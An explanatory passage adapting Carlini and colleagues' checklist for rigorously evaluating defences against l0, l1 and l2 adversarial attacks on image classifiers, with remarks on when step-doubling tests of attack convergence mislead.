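Carlini and colleagues drew up a checklist from mistakes they had seen in published evaluations. They warn that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could pass all of them. The list below adapts the items that matter most for l0, l1 and l2 attacks.

1. **State the threat model.** Give the norm, the budget, the range of pixel values and what the attacker knows. For l0, specify whether the budget counts pixels or colour values.
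2. **Report accuracy without an attack**, because a defence that ruins ordinary accuracy is of little use.
3. **Start with a strong attack for the norm.** In 2019 Carlini and colleagues suggested EAD for l1 and Carlini–Wagner for l2. Later tests favour APGD-l1 or PDPGD for l1, DDN or APGD for l2, and σ-zero or Sparse-AutoAttack for l0.
4. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Attack the complete system, change the loss if necessary, and average over any randomness.
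5. **Double the number of steps.** If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished.
6. **Vary the step size and the other settings**, and use at least ten random starting points at least once.
7. **Plot robust accuracy against the budget.** It should never rise as the budget grows, and it should reach zero when the budget is large enough.
8. **Compare attacks that should differ in strength.** Many steps should beat one step, and an attack with gradients should beat one without. Random noise should do worst, even with 10,000 or more samples per image.
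9. **Try a transfer attack** from a similar network without the defence.
10. **Combine the results image by image.** An image counts as robust only if every attack failed on it.
11. **Publish the code, the trained network and every setting**, including how the researchers chose the settings.

The doubling test in item 5 can make an attack appear to have converged when it hasn't. If the gradient is zero, 200 steps achieve no more than 100. The same happens when a fixed step size makes the attack jump back and forth. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levelled off after a few steps, at a value below the one APGD reached. A flat curve is therefore convincing evidence of convergence only if it stays flat with a different step size, a different loss and new starting points.
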